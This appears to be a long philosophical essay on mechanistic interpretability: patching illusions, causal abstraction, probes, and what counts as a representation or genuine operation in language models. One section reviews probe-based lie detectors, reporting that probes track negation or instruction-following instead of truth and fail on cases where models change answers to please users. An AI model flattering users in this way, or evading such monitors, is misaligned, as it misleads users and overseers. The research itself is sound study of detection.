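The problem seems much rarer in models that nobody has tampered with. In GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did in one search on a grammar task, though Liu and Chen had barred this search from the part of the state that seemed to carry the real signal. Their test is also unreliable when every neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual. As far as anyone can tell, ordinary swaps in these models mostly work through the mechanisms the models normally use, but a search for any intervention that succeeds may find one that works through a different mechanism.

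### Patches that work through unrelated pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had already described how a patch could mislead in this way. In a toy example, part of a model's state consists of two numbers. The first is 1 when the right answer is "John" and −1 when it is "Mary", but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0 in normal use, but a positive value would push the model towards "John". The model gets its answers from somewhere else.

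The state is (−1, 0) in a run where the answer is "Mary" and (1, 0) in a run where it is "John". Copying either number alone from the John run into the Mary run has no effect, because the model doesn't use the first and the second is 0 in both runs. But a researcher can copy the sum of the two numbers and leave their difference unchanged. The sum goes from −1 to 1 and the difference stays at −1, so the new state is (0, 1). The second number is now positive, which makes the model more likely to answer "John".

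The patch combines a number that differs between the two names but has no effect on the model's output with another that affects the output but is the same for both names. This makes it look as though the researcher has found where the model keeps track of the names, even though neither number does that. Makelov and colleagues found a patch that worked roughly like this in one MLP layer of a language model.

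Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) disputed their conclusion in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objecting that a patch isn't flawed just because it uses directions that later layers ignore. As Sutter, Yao and colleagues summarize the point in *Parasite Features* (2026), a network's real representation of something need not lie at right angles to those directions. A good patch may therefore change some values that later layers don't use.

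In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) suggest a more useful check, comparing the effect of the patched part with the effect of copying the whole state. In the toy case, copying the whole state does nothing, so an effect from copying part of it should look suspicious. They prove that if a state is split into parts at right angles, the effects of the parts add up, at least approximately and for small changes, to the effect of the whole. If one part has a larger effect than the whole, the rest must push the output back. In the toy case, copying the sum raises the second number by 1, and copying the difference lowers it by 1.

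Published results often show such an excess. On CausalGym, a collection of tests for these methods, the median score of DAS is two to three times the score for copying the whole state. But most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the goal of the search, so that it aimed for the effect the network itself produces instead of the largest effect it could find. A higher score therefore does not by itself show that DAS isolates a concept more cleanly.

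In the Dallas experiment, the Texas features were trained to reproduce the activity of Claude's MLPs, not to change its answers. This makes the switch to Sacramento harder to explain as an effect the training selected for, although a very strong intervention could still have put Claude into an unnatural state.

### From one state to a whole algorithm

Researchers often want to go further and conclude that a network follows a whole series of steps. In one puzzle that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees, the task is to judge whether the relation within one pair of objects is the same as the relation within another. The answer is "yes" for circle–circle and star–star, because both pairs match, and for circle–square and star–moon, because neither does. The answer is "no" for circle–circle and star–moon. A simple algorithm for this puzzle works out whether each pair matches and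 then compares the two results.

The theory of causal abstraction offers a definition of what it would take for a network to implement this algorithm. It treats both the algorithm and the network as systems of variables that depend on one another, and it compares how they respond to interchange interventions, which are swaps between two runs:

1. Run the algorithm on a source input and save the value of one step, such as whether the first pair matches. Do the same with the network and the part of its state that supposedly corresponds to this step.
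2. Run both on a base input, but put in the saved values.
3. Check whether the two outputs agree.

Suppose the source is circle–square and star–star, and the base is circle–circle and star–star. After the swap, the algorithm treats the first pair as different and answers "no". A network that implements the algorithm should also answer "no", even though the correct answer for the base input is "yes".

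To make the swap, researchers need to know which part of the network's state corresponds to the step. They specify this with an alignment map, a reversible function that turns the activations into a new set of numbers and assigns some of them to each step. Because the function is reversible, researchers can change the new numbers and convert them back into activations. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under a given map if the outputs agree for every base and source.

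In practice, researchers test a sample of pairs and report the interchange-intervention accuracy, or IIA. If N(b, s) is the network's output on base b after a swap from source s, and A(b, s) is the algorithm's, then

IIA = (number of tested pairs with N(b, s) = A(b, s)) ÷ (number of tested pairs)

A map is necessary because networks seldom store one piece of information in one neuron. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a network that learned the puzzle with the pairs. Researchers could not match the steps of the algorithm to separate groups of neurons until they rotated the space of activations, which means describing the same state along new axes.

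### Any network, any algorithm

A rotation is a very simple map, but nothing in the definition requires simplicity. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this makes the definition nearly empty. For any algorithm that solves a task and any network that solves it too, there is a map under which the network implements the algorithm. The proof needs some further assumptions, which they consider reasonable for real networks:

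- It must be possible to list the inputs one by one, as it is with texts.
- Every layer must preserve all the information about the input.
- For every possible output, each layer must have some state that leads to it.
- The network must be big enough for the algorithm's steps to fit into it in the right order.

The proof relies on a map complicated enough to do the algorithm's computing itself, so that the network only passes on the result. If a layer preserves all the information about the input, the map can work out the value of any step in any algorithm from that layer. If every output also has some state that leads to it, the map can convert the swapped numbers back into a state that gives whatever answer the algorithm requires.

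Geiger, Harding and Icard give a small example of how a map can find a step that no component carries out. Their circuit for the puzzle has two inner parts. One records whether the first pair matches. The other works out the final answer directly from all four objects, without using the first part. Neither records whether the second pair matches, but the second pair matches exactly when the two parts have the same value. A map that combines both parts can therefore find a variable for the second pair, and under this map the circuit implements the step-by-step algorithm.

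The interventions for this map are odd. To imitate changing the result for the first pair, a researcher must rebuild the part that computes the answer so that it uses only the second pair. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that exact agreement under interventions does not establish where in the network each variable is.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues also showed that a computer can learn such maps in practice. One of their tasks was indirect object identification. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm they tested has one inner step, which records whether the giver was named first or second. They tried to match this algorithm to Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, using reversible neural networks as maps.

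The match was perfect for untrained models of every size, which had random weights and could not do the task. The theorem doesn't cover these models, since it assumes that the network solves the task. But IIA only scores runs in which a swap has taken place, so the map could supply the answer in every scored run. The two smallest models did not learn the task even with full training, and afterwards they scored somewhat lower than they had with random weights.

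The method failed on one algorithm the team also tested for the pairs puzzle, whose only inner step copies the first object. IIA stayed at about 50%, and they suspect that their map was too small. Geiger, Harding and Icard write that even these powerful maps could not be learned, but this seems true only of that algorithm.

If any reversible map is allowed, a perfect score shows that a layer contains enough information about the input and that the later layers can produce the required answers. A random network can meet both conditions, so the score doesn't show how a network solves a task, or even whether it does.

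### An old argument about rocks

Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that if running a program only means having states that correspond to the program's states, then almost everything runs every program. A rock warming in the sun, for instance, passes through a long series of slightly different physical states. If a program goes from state A to state B and back to A, we can pair the rock's first state with A, its second with B and its third with A, so the rock has run the program under this loose definition.

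The usual answer is that the pairing covers only what actually happened. A computer running a program would also have responded correctly to different input, and nobody has shown that the rock would have. David Chalmers added that the program's states have separate parts, and that each part needs its own counterpart in the physical system, with the same causal relations among the counterparts as among the parts.

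The theorem about networks is harder to answer because it holds even when these demands are met. The algorithm's steps have separate counterparts in the network, and the network responds correctly to every swap, including swaps that never occur in normal use. The network still differs from the rock, because someone who knew the map could use it to control the network's output, whereas pairing rock states with program states gives nobody any control over the rock.

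Geiger, Harding and Icard think that this control is all an interventionist can require for a network to implement an algorithm. They accept the surprising result that, in this minimal sense, every network that meets the assumptions implements every algorithm for its task. But they hold that a network may implement an algorithm even when citing that algorithm does little to explain the network's behaviour.

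### Keeping the map simple

A more common response is to allow only simple maps, usually linear ones. A linear map can rotate, stretch and combine directions in activation space, but it can't carry out a long computation of its own. The restriction also makes sense because the network's later layers can easily use information that a linear map can extract.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues found some support for this in the largest model they tested. A map with eight layers scored nearly perfectly at every stage of training, even before the model had begun to learn the task. As training went on, maps with only one or two layers also became good enough. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only once the model was fully trained, and their scores roughly followed the model's own performance. We would expect this if training gradually organizes information into a form the model can use. The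 simplicity of the map a network needs is therefore more informative than the existence of a map.

But the team admit that they can't turn this intuition into a formal argument for linear maps. They also found that a linear map sometimes scores higher than the network's own accuracy, so the map may have learned part of the task itself. A rule that allows only linear maps could also miss real structure, because some small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols store them in a way that no linear map can separate. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no such case for a causal variable in a pretrained large language model.

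Sutter, Yao and colleagues show that linear maps can also find steps that aren't there. They invented a rule that no English speaker follows, in which a male subject takes a singular verb and a female subject a plural one, as in "the woman next to the counter are". They trained a nearly minimal linear map on a Pythia model and found that they could push the model towards plural verbs, as the rule requires, by swapping the supposed gender state. The model has one direction that separates male from female subjects and another that controls the verb, and the map had joined them. They call the result a parasite feature.

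This rule is hard to believe, but a parasite can look more plausible. Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of two-digit additions right, and it might do so by carrying a one, as children learn to do. If so, since 27 + 64 requires a carry and 18 + 11 doesn't, swapping the carry state from the second problem into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a state, but a slightly more flexible linear map found one, and the swaps changed the answers as predicted.

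The researchers then deleted the two directions that the map had used. Accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting two random directions left it at about 99.1%. The model apparently relies little on the supposed carry, though it could instead have a backup. A picture of the model's responses also suggested that the carry matters little. The direction that separated the two kinds of problem was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer, whereas in a test on ordinary subject-verb agreement the two could line up.

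Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can always make such a connection if the two directions exist and the groups of inputs are far enough apart relative to the spread within each group. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. A high score with a linear map is better evidence than a high score with an arbitrary one, because a linear map is less able to create the connection itself. But it still doesn't show whether the model connects what the researchers read with what they changed.

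*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) gives a different reason to take linear structure seriously. Sun and Toneva wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and built them into transformers. Four sort the list and two count. They made a hundred variants of each program, all of which were right at least 96% of the time, so it would have been hard to tell them apart by accuracy alone.

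They then scored how alike two programs were by measuring how well a linear transformation could turn one network's internal states into the other's. A score of 1 means the programs are indistinguishable by this measure. The sorting programs averaged 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the counting programs. In these cases, at least, linear similarity reflected how the networks worked, not just what they answered. It helped that the researchers already knew which program each network ran, which nobody knows for a chatbot.

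### Trying the map on new inputs

Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest judging an explanation by whether it predicts what a system will do in untested cases. Suppose a child solves the puzzle with pairs of shapes and pairs of faces, and our explanation is that the child works out whether each pair matches and then compares the results. If the child can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we should expect the child to solve it with arrows too. If the child fails, the state we identified may stand for sameness of faces rather than sameness in general.

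The same test separates some good maps from bad ones. The maps that Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained on indirect object identification worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed when the names had not appeared in training. This is a serious flaw, since the algorithm is supposed to work for any pair of names.

Geiger, Harding and Icard describe an encouraging result in which researchers used linear maps to locate the steps a model takes when it judges whether a price falls between two others. These steps helped the researchers predict whether the model would still succeed on variants of the task, such as one with prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. The model tended to get a new problem right when it handled the problem with the procedure it already used.

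A simple map that still works on new kinds of input gives much stronger support than a high score on familiar ones, because an accidental link between two directions is unlikely to hold for names, objects or currencies that weren't used to find it. How far the result generalizes depends on how different the new inputs are, and a map may keep working only because all the inputs share the accidental link.

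### The multiplication table again

The multiplication table meets all of these restrictions. The map is very simple and requires no search, because the register holds the first factor directly. If the experimenter uses only the numbers from 1 to 12, the register never takes a value that it couldn't have in normal use. When tested against an algorithm that reads two factors and multiplies them, the machine scores 100% on every swap.

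The machine scores so well because causal abstraction compares only each step's output for each input. For numbers up to 12, multiplying the factors and looking up the answer in a table give the same results, so they count as the same step. To tell them apart, we need an algorithm with more steps inside the multiplication. For example, someone who works out 12 × 7 by adding 10 × 7 and 2 × 7 has to remember the 70 while working out the rest. The machine has no state for the 70, so with a simple map there would be nothing to swap.

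The other option is to put a 13 in the register. A device that multiplies could still produce the right answer, but the table has no entry for 13. An intervention can therefore also test generalization, if the new value leads to a combination that the system could not have stored. The swap that made Claude answer "Sacramento" did not test this, because California and its capital must have appeared together many times in the training text.

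## When a causal state counts as a representation

An internal state can affect a model's output without representing anything, so philosophers who want "representation" to mean more than "has effects" add further conditions. The grammatical number of a subject is a good test case for these conditions. In "The man with the children waves at us", the verb has to agree with "man" and not with the nearer noun, "children". If a state inside a language model seems to track whether the subject is singular or plural, the conditions should tell us whether that state counts as a representation of number.

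Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle is what does the representing, such as ink on paper or, here, a pattern of activations. The content is what the vehicle represents, in this case that the subject is singular. One vehicle can have several contents. For example, the same activations might also represent which noun is the subject.

### Information

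*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three conditions for an internal state to count as a representation of a property. The state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the state to misrepresent the property. Philosophers of cognitive science widely accept some version of these conditions, and Harding aims to turn them into tests that researchers can run on language models.

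The first test needs only a probe. Information here means mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If half the sentences have singular subjects and half have plural ones, someone who hasn't seen a sentence has exactly one bit of uncertainty about its subject, as with a fair coin. Write Z for the number and h for the state. The state then carries this much information:

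I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

H(Z) is the uncertainty before seeing the state, which is 1 bit, and H(Z | h) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can measure the remaining uncertainty directly, but a probe sets an upper limit on it. Suppose a probe is right 90% of the time and always gives its answer a probability of 90%. Its average surprise at the right answer, known as its cross-entropy, is

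−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

The remaining uncertainty is at most 0.47 bits, so the state carries at least 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. A probe that is right 75% of the time establishes a minimum of only 0.19 bits, and one that does no better than chance establishes nothing. These are lower limits because a better probe might find more.

The figures describe a range of states across many sentences. A single state carries information only to someone who knows what other states would have meant.

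### Use

For the second condition, Harding asks what would happen if the information were deleted and everything else stayed the same. A model that uses the number state should then give "waves" and "wave" roughly equal probability instead of favoring "waves". A switch from "is" to "was" would not count, because the number would still be right even though the model might predict the text less well. Deleting the number also should not make the model worse at predicting the verb in "The man with the children waved", because "waved" is the same in the singular and plural.

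It is hard to test whether a model uses grammatical number by deleting it from the model's internal state, because nobody knows how the later layers read number from that state. Harding uses probes in place of those layers. The probes should be small and preferably linear, since there is some evidence that networks read their own states linearly. A deletion counts only if it makes every successful probe of this kind less certain. Otherwise, researchers might remove number from one part of the state while the model still read it from another. The model would then still produce the correct verb forms, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that it doesn't use number.

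A deletion can also remove too much. Suppose it garbles the model's record of which noun is the subject. The model might then become less reliable at choosing between "waves" and "wave" because it no longer has the information about whether the verb goes with "man" or "children", even if it never used what the researchers meant to delete. Harding therefore requires probes for other properties to give nearly the same readings before and after the deletion. No experiment can check every property, so Harding treats the full test as an ideal that real experiments approach to different degrees.

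### Error

To find out whether the state can be wrong, researchers need sentences on which the model fails:

1. Find a sentence where the model prefers the wrong verb, such as "The man with the children wave at us".
2. Check with probes whether the state reads "plural".
3. Change it to "singular" and leave the other information as it was.
4. See whether the model now prefers "waves".

If a language model gives a singular subject a plural verb and its internal state encoded the subject as plural, the model chose the wrong verb because the state misrepresented the subject. If the state encoded "singular" throughout, the error has another cause. If the model's states carry no information about number, the model doesn't represent number at all, so the error isn't a misrepresentation.

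Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, had already run much of this test on an LSTM, an older kind of language model that reads word by word and updates a running memory. They trained probes to read the number of the main verb from the model's states. In one part of the second layer, the probes were right 90% of the time when the model chose the right verb and 62% of the time when it chose the wrong one. In one set of sentences, a noun of the opposite number came between the subject and the verb. When the model got these wrong, the probes' accuracy fell below chance after that noun. Giulianelli and colleagues conclude that the states no longer contained the information, but accuracy below chance suggests an error more than a loss, as if the states had picked up the number of the wrong noun.

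They then stopped the model just after the subject, shifted its state slightly towards the correct reading, and let it continue. After "An official estimate issued in 2003", the model originally gave "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests". With the correction, it gave "suggests" a clearly higher probability. Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on ordinary sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on grammatical nonsense. The first gain is only about three of 41 sentences, but the second is about 18 of 369.

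The experiment is good evidence that the model uses the state and that the state can be wrong, but it is less clear what the state stands for. Subjects and verbs agree in correct English, so a state that stands for "the subject is plural" would give the same results as one that stands for "a plural verb is coming".

### Where Yetman disagrees

Yetman offers four conditions that are jointly sufficient for a state to represent a feature, and takes no position on whether they are also necessary:

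- Information: the state carries information about the feature.
- Exploitability: the system can make use of that information.
- Behaviour: using it enables robust behaviour related to the feature.
- Role: the state is part of the mechanism that causes this behaviour.

Yetman uses a map of Toronto to explain when something counts as a representation. You can exploit the map's information if you can use it to find your way, but not if you can only use the map to soak up spilled milk. The map also carries information about which inks the printer had in stock, but it doesn't represent the inks, because nothing you do with the map depends on them. Behaviour is robust if small changes in circumstances don't disrupt it. In an example Yetman takes from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, a squirrel reaches a bird feeder under many different conditions, and we can explain this simply by saying that it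 represents the feeder and the space around it.

Yetman's first disagreement with Harding is about whether a representation should be tied to one task. Harding's conditions establish only that a model represents number for a particular task, such as choosing verbs. Yetman thinks this is too narrow, since a map of Toronto explains how someone can get from any part of the city to any other, not just from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. Similarly, a state that represents the number of a subject should matter wherever number matters. If researchers change it from singular to plural, the model should also become more likely to refer back to the subject as "they". Changing a state that only prepares the model for a plural verb would not have this effect, so testing several tasks can distinguish representing the subject's number from preparing for a verb, even when testing one task cannot. Harding's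 narrower claim is safer after a single experiment, but Yetman's is closer to what people usually mean when they say that a model represents something.

Harding and Yetman also disagree about whether a state must be able to misrepresent to count as a representation. Harding requires this because representations should explain failures as well as successes. Yetman doesn't, because an accurate representation can lead to failure and an inaccurate one to success. Someone who holds an accurate map upside down will reliably get lost, while a driver who stays on the highways will do fine with a map that shows only the highways correctly.

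These examples show that a wrong representation doesn't always lead to failure. But Harding agrees that failure is only the typical result, and the condition requires only that error be possible. The map that is wrong about everything except highways even supports Harding, because it can be wrong about the other streets only if it represents them as being somewhere. Yetman also points out that knowledge is a representational state that can't be false. But knowing that it is raining requires believing it, and that belief could have been false.

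### Why the other ten per cent are errors

Error is hard to explain if representing is just carrying information. Goldstein and Levinstein note that the philosopher Fred Dretske treats carrying information as factive, so a state can carry the information that the subject is plural only if the subject is plural. If a state represented only the information it carried in this sense, it could never be wrong. Mutual information is less strict, since a state can carry it while being right only 90% of the time.

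Correlation alone doesn't explain why the other 10% count as errors. Suppose the state takes the value "plural" for every plural subject, and also for singular subjects followed closely by a plural noun, as in "the man with the children". We could say that it represents plural subjects and is sometimes wrong, or that it represents "plural subject or plural noun nearby" and is always right. Both descriptions fit the same correlations.

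Shea argues that a state's content depends partly on what the system's behaviour is for. As Harding summarises the theory, a state represents something when it carries information that helps explain how the system performs a "task function", a robust behaviour that selection or learning has stabilised. Each time the model predicted "wave" after "the man with the children" and the text continued with "waves", training adjusted the weights to make that mistake less likely. The state exists in its present form because tracking the subject's number reduced such mistakes. Its function is therefore to track the subject's number, and it misrepresents that number when it tracks "children" instead.

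Coelho Mollo and Millière take a similar view in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). They hold that a state counts as a representation only if it carries information about something, and evolution, learning or training selected it because carrying that information helped the system. Applying this to language models raises unsettled questions. Harding points out that models go through several stages of training with different goals, and that people give them tasks they weren't trained for, sometimes with only a few examples in the prompt. It is unclear whether learning from those examples can give a state a function.

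Grammatical number is a feature of text, so representing it doesn't show whether a model that learns from text can represent anything else. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, discusses models whose internal states mirror the relations between colours or the order of historical events. Such a match could be a coincidence, or a by-product of a match with something else, such as patterns in text. The match helps make a state a representation of the world only if the model uses it in a way that explains the model's success. Coelho Mollo and Millière think later training can meet this condition, because when developers reward accurate answers, success depends not only on which words usually come next but also on how the world is. The charge that models only match patterns raises the same difficulties whether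 their states represent the world or only text, since a model could match patterns using states that stand for cities or for plural nouns.

### Probes for truth

Researchers looking for a representation of truth have had trouble establishing which property a state tracks. Such a representation might reveal when a model outputs something that its own internal states mark as false. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) used probes to look for one in Meta's LLaMA model, but the probes failed on negated statements. They were right 81 to 83% of the time on plain scientific facts, but only 37 to 41% of the time on negations such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun." After the researchers added the plain versions of these facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, the probes still got only 53 to 60% of the negated facts right.

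Levinstein and Herrmann list many properties that the probes might have picked up instead of truth, including "true and contains no negation", "commonly believed" and "asserted in textbooks". More data would rule out some of these but not all, because people can reliably label only statements whose truth is fairly uncontroversial, and such statements tend to be commonly believed.

They also tried a method that needs no labels. It trains a probe to give a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1, with one of them close to 1. The idea is that such a probe has probably found how the model represents truth. Most of the probes instead learned to detect negation. At the last layer, one gave plain statements an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, whether or not they were true, and was 55% accurate.

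Later work found better signals. Bürger and colleagues (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, identified two directions in a model's activations. One separates true from false statements whether or not they contain a negation, and the other also separates them but reverses when the statement is negated. Taking both into account, they built a classifier that was 94% accurate on simple statements. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, tracked these signals through all 32 layers of a Llama model. A probe trained on affirmative statements about cities classified such statements almost perfectly from the fourth layer on. But between the fourth and tenth layers it labeled nearly all negated statements wrongly, and it classified them well only from the middle layers on. The direction that works regardless of negation was weak in early layers and later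 became the stronger of the two.

This may explain some of the earlier failures, but it can't easily explain those Levinstein and Herrmann found, because they took their states from the last few layers of a 60-layer model. Perhaps the older model had no general signal, or the probes picked up something easier to detect. Poulis and colleagues also found that the signal generalises poorly to statements that take several steps to check, such as how many of five cities are in Germany.

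A model may not use a signal, even if the signal generalises. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on five kinds of truth, including facts, logic and fiction. Probes trained on one kind worked well on the others, but they scored about 0.55, where 0.5 is chance, on cases where a model changes its answer to please the user. A probe trained on all of these cases together did well on all of them, so the model's states contain a general signal. But pushing the model along this general direction made its answers slightly worse, while pushing it along directions specific to one kind of truth made it more confident in correct answers. By Harding's conditions, the specific directions are better candidates for representations, because nobody has shown that the model uses the information in the general one.

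Levinstein and Herrmann compare such cases to forecasting share prices by asking your uncle, who is always wrong, and predicting the opposite. Your forecasts are excellent, and all the information in them comes from your uncle. But they aren't his beliefs, because he buys shares based on his original, wrong predictions.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin, Bürger and colleagues, 2026) tested eight probes from earlier work on data that separated truth from related properties. Many of the probes still strongly tracked something other than truth, such as whether the model was following its instructions or how likely its response was.

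Yetman replies to Levinstein and Herrmann that even if a probe detects what is commonly believed, the state it reads still carries indirect information about truth. Cells in the visual cortex respond directly to patterns of light on the retina, yet the brain treats their activity as information about objects. This is a fair defence of the first condition, but it doesn't establish what the state represents. In vision, the rest of the brain uses the cells' activity to deal with objects. For truth, we would need to show that the model uses the state as a sign of truth even where truth and common belief differ.

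### The register meets the conditions

The machine that multiplies by finding a row and column in a stored table keeps the first factor in a register. If all 12 possible factors are equally common, the register carries log₂ 12 ≈ 3.6 bits about the first factor, which is the maximum possible. If someone blanks the register, the machine can't find the right row. If a fault puts a 9 there when the problem is 7 × 8, the machine prints 72, and correcting the register to 7 makes it print 56. The register therefore passes all of Harding's tests, including the one for error.

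The register also meets Yetman's conditions of information, exploitability and role, so only the requirement of robust behaviour could exclude it. The machine fails when a factor exceeds 12, but Yetman's discussion of heuristics makes it hard to exclude the register for this reason. BERT, an early language model, judged whether one sentence follows from another partly by checking whether the first contains all the words of the second. This works on many common test sets but fails on one that researchers designed to expose it. Yetman concludes that robustness depends on the task and the environment, and that no single limit applies everywhere. By this standard, the machine multiplies robustly from 1 to 12. A table that went up to 1,000 would make the machine more robust, although it would still look up its answers.

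Requiring a history of selection doesn't exclude the register either. An engineer put it there to hold the first factor, and if only learning counts as selection, training could produce something similar. Chang and colleagues trained small networks on random tables. The networks formed states for an intermediate value because doing so reduced their errors, but they could generalize only by matching patterns.

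The natural conclusion is that the register represents the first factor and that the machine still only looks up its answers. Similarly, a librarian who looks up a book by its shelf number relies on a representation of where the book is. Robustness distinguishes systems by degree, while the other conditions concern what a state is and how it came about. These conditions can support premise 2 of the causal-state argument, that a model works through states that stand for things, but they don't support premise 3, that such a process can't be pattern matching.

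### Shapes and meanings

A more radical critic can deny that meaning plays any part in how a model works. Yetman says that information "plays no causal role", and Harding says that the vehicle, the state that carries the information, is what interacts with the rest of the system. The next layer multiplies and adds the same numbers in the same way whatever they stand for. So it can seem that a model only manipulates patterns of numbers, and that "plural" is just researchers' name for one of them.

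John Searle made this kind of worry famous in 1980. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook in English. People pass in questions in Chinese, and he uses the rulebook to work out which characters to send back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of the Chinese. Searle argued that a program works only with the form of its symbols (syntax), which is not enough to give them meaning (semantics). He later extended the argument to neural networks.

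Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that Searle's subject is understanding, not whether an internal state has a meaning. Suppose a man who knows no English produces English sentences by following rules. He puts a red counter on the desk after some nouns and a blue one after others, and if the counter is red, he adds an "s" to the verb. The red counter carries information about whether the noun is singular or plural, the man uses it to produce the right verb, and it can be wrong, but he has no idea what it means. Searle would say that the counter has a meaning only for people who interpret it. Shea tries to avoid this by basing meaning on a history of learning or selection. But even if Searle is right about understanding, the counter can still meet all the conditions for a representation in the causal-state argument.

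In *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983), Stephen Stich argued that a science of the mind should do without content and instead describe the form of internal states and how they cause one another. One of his examples is Mrs. T, an old woman who has lost most of her memory. She still says that President McKinley was assassinated, but she can't say what an assassination is or whether McKinley is dead. Intuitively, she clearly doesn't believe that he was assassinated, and Stich took this to show that what we count someone as believing depends on what else they believe. On his syntactic theory, we could call the singular state "A" and list the words that produce it and the verbs it makes more likely, without saying what it represents.

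With such a list, we could predict everything the state does with the words on it. But "man", "each of the children" and "what she said" have little in common except that they are singular as subjects and take verb forms like "waves", "is" and "has". Someone who knows that the state stands for a singular subject can predict what it will do with a noun that isn't on the list. Stich could reply that we might define the same group of words by how they behave in text, without mentioning meaning. For grammatical number, the two descriptions may be nearly equivalent, since number is itself a matter of how words behave.

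In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske argued that content can help explain what an internal state does without being an extra force. He agreed that meaning can seem causally irrelevant. When a soprano's singing shatters a glass, its pitch and loudness break the glass, and the words could mean something else without changing the result. But we can also ask why an internal state has the effects it has. In a thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room cools and switches on the heating. The bending turns the heating on, but someone connected the strip to the heating because its bending indicates the temperature. Dretske argued that learning makes similar connections in animals that learn. A state comes to control a movement because of what it indicates, so its content helps explain why it has that effect.

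This fits the number state well. Training strengthened the link from the singular state to "waves" because that state tended to occur when the subject was singular. Verbs in modern Swedish don't change with the subject's number, so there would be no reason for such a link to form in a model trained only on Swedish, even if the model tracked number for other purposes.

The usual objection is that this explains only how the model came to be the way it is. The activations alone determine which verb it produces. An exact copy that formed by accident would produce the same verbs, but on Dretske's account its states would have no content, because nothing had recruited them. Dretske's theory therefore gives content a role in explaining the model's structure, but no additional influence on any particular output.

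Frances Egan gives content a smaller role in "How to Think about Mental Content" (2014). She argues that a computational theory specifies which mathematical function a system computes and how its physical states compute it. In her view, a description such as "this state represents a plural subject" is a gloss, which connects the mathematics to the ability we want to understand but isn't part of the theory. A gloss can be useful or misleading, and which one is best depends partly on what we want to explain. The full account of the number state would then concern vectors and operations on them, and calling one direction "plural" would help us see why those operations produce grammatical sentences.

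### What the causal-state argument needs

The causal-state argument requires a state's causal role to fit its content, but the content itself need not cause anything. A state that stands for "plural" should normally arise from plural subjects and favour plural verbs, and changing it should change the verb accordingly. Similarly, the key to a flat opens the door because of its shape, and the flat's address has no effect on the lock. But it is still true that the key is for that flat, and knowing this tells you which door it will open.

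Neurons respond to chemical and electrical signals, not to what those signals mean. So if a system merely manipulates shapes whenever the meaning of its internal states has no causal effect, then brains merely manipulate shapes too. Searle thought that brains have special causal powers that programs lack, but that is a further claim. It doesn't follow from the fact that only the states that carry meaning, and not the meaning itself, are causes.

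A state's fit with its content must be more than a coincidence. The supposed gender state that Sutter, Yao and colleagues used to switch verbs between singular and plural also appeared to fit its content. But training on ordinary English text would not have rewarded the model for connecting gender with verb number. Dretske asks why a state has its effects, which helps separate this case from real grammatical number, where training explains the effects. Egan could reject the gender gloss without appealing to training history, because the gloss misdescribes what the model computes when nobody is intervening.

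## What makes an operation on internal states more than a match

A state inside a language model can stand for Texas even if the model only uses it to produce an associated word. Similarly, someone who hears "knife" and thinks of a fork represents both things without reasoning about either. Premise 3 of the causal-state argument is that a process operating on such states is not pattern matching, so we need to examine the operations as well as the states. Philosophers have proposed several standards for what makes a step from one state to another more than an association. For a few networks, researchers have worked out the steps in enough detail to test these standards.

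### Steps that depend on the subject

Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, starts from the idea that a good step between representations is faithful to what they represent. If the inputs are true, the output should be true, or at least likely to be. A content-specific step is faithful only because of the particular contents involved. Going straight from "Fido is a dog" to "Fido barks" usually works, but only because dogs bark. A content-general step works the same way whatever the contents are. It leads from "all sparrows fly" and "Abe is a sparrow" to "Abe flies", and from "all meerkats are skittish" and "Oleg is a meerkat" to "Oleg is skittish".

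To distinguish an operation from a match, we can ask whether we can work out how a system should handle other inputs from how it handles one. We can work out exactly what to do with meerkats from the step about sparrows, but the step from dogs to barking is no help with parrots.

By this test, the step from Texas to Austin in the Dallas experiment is content-specific, because we can't infer the capital of Ohio from it. Claude must have learned each state's capital separately.

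The result of the test depends on the level of description. At the lowest level, every neural network multiplies and adds numbers in the same way whatever they stand for, which would make every network content-general. Shea applies the distinction at the level where patterns of activation represent things. The machine that multiplies by looking up answers in a stored table finds every entry in the same way, but at the level of numbers it has 144 separate content-specific steps. The step from 7 and 8 to 56 is right only because someone stored 56 there, and it has no bearing on 7 × 9.

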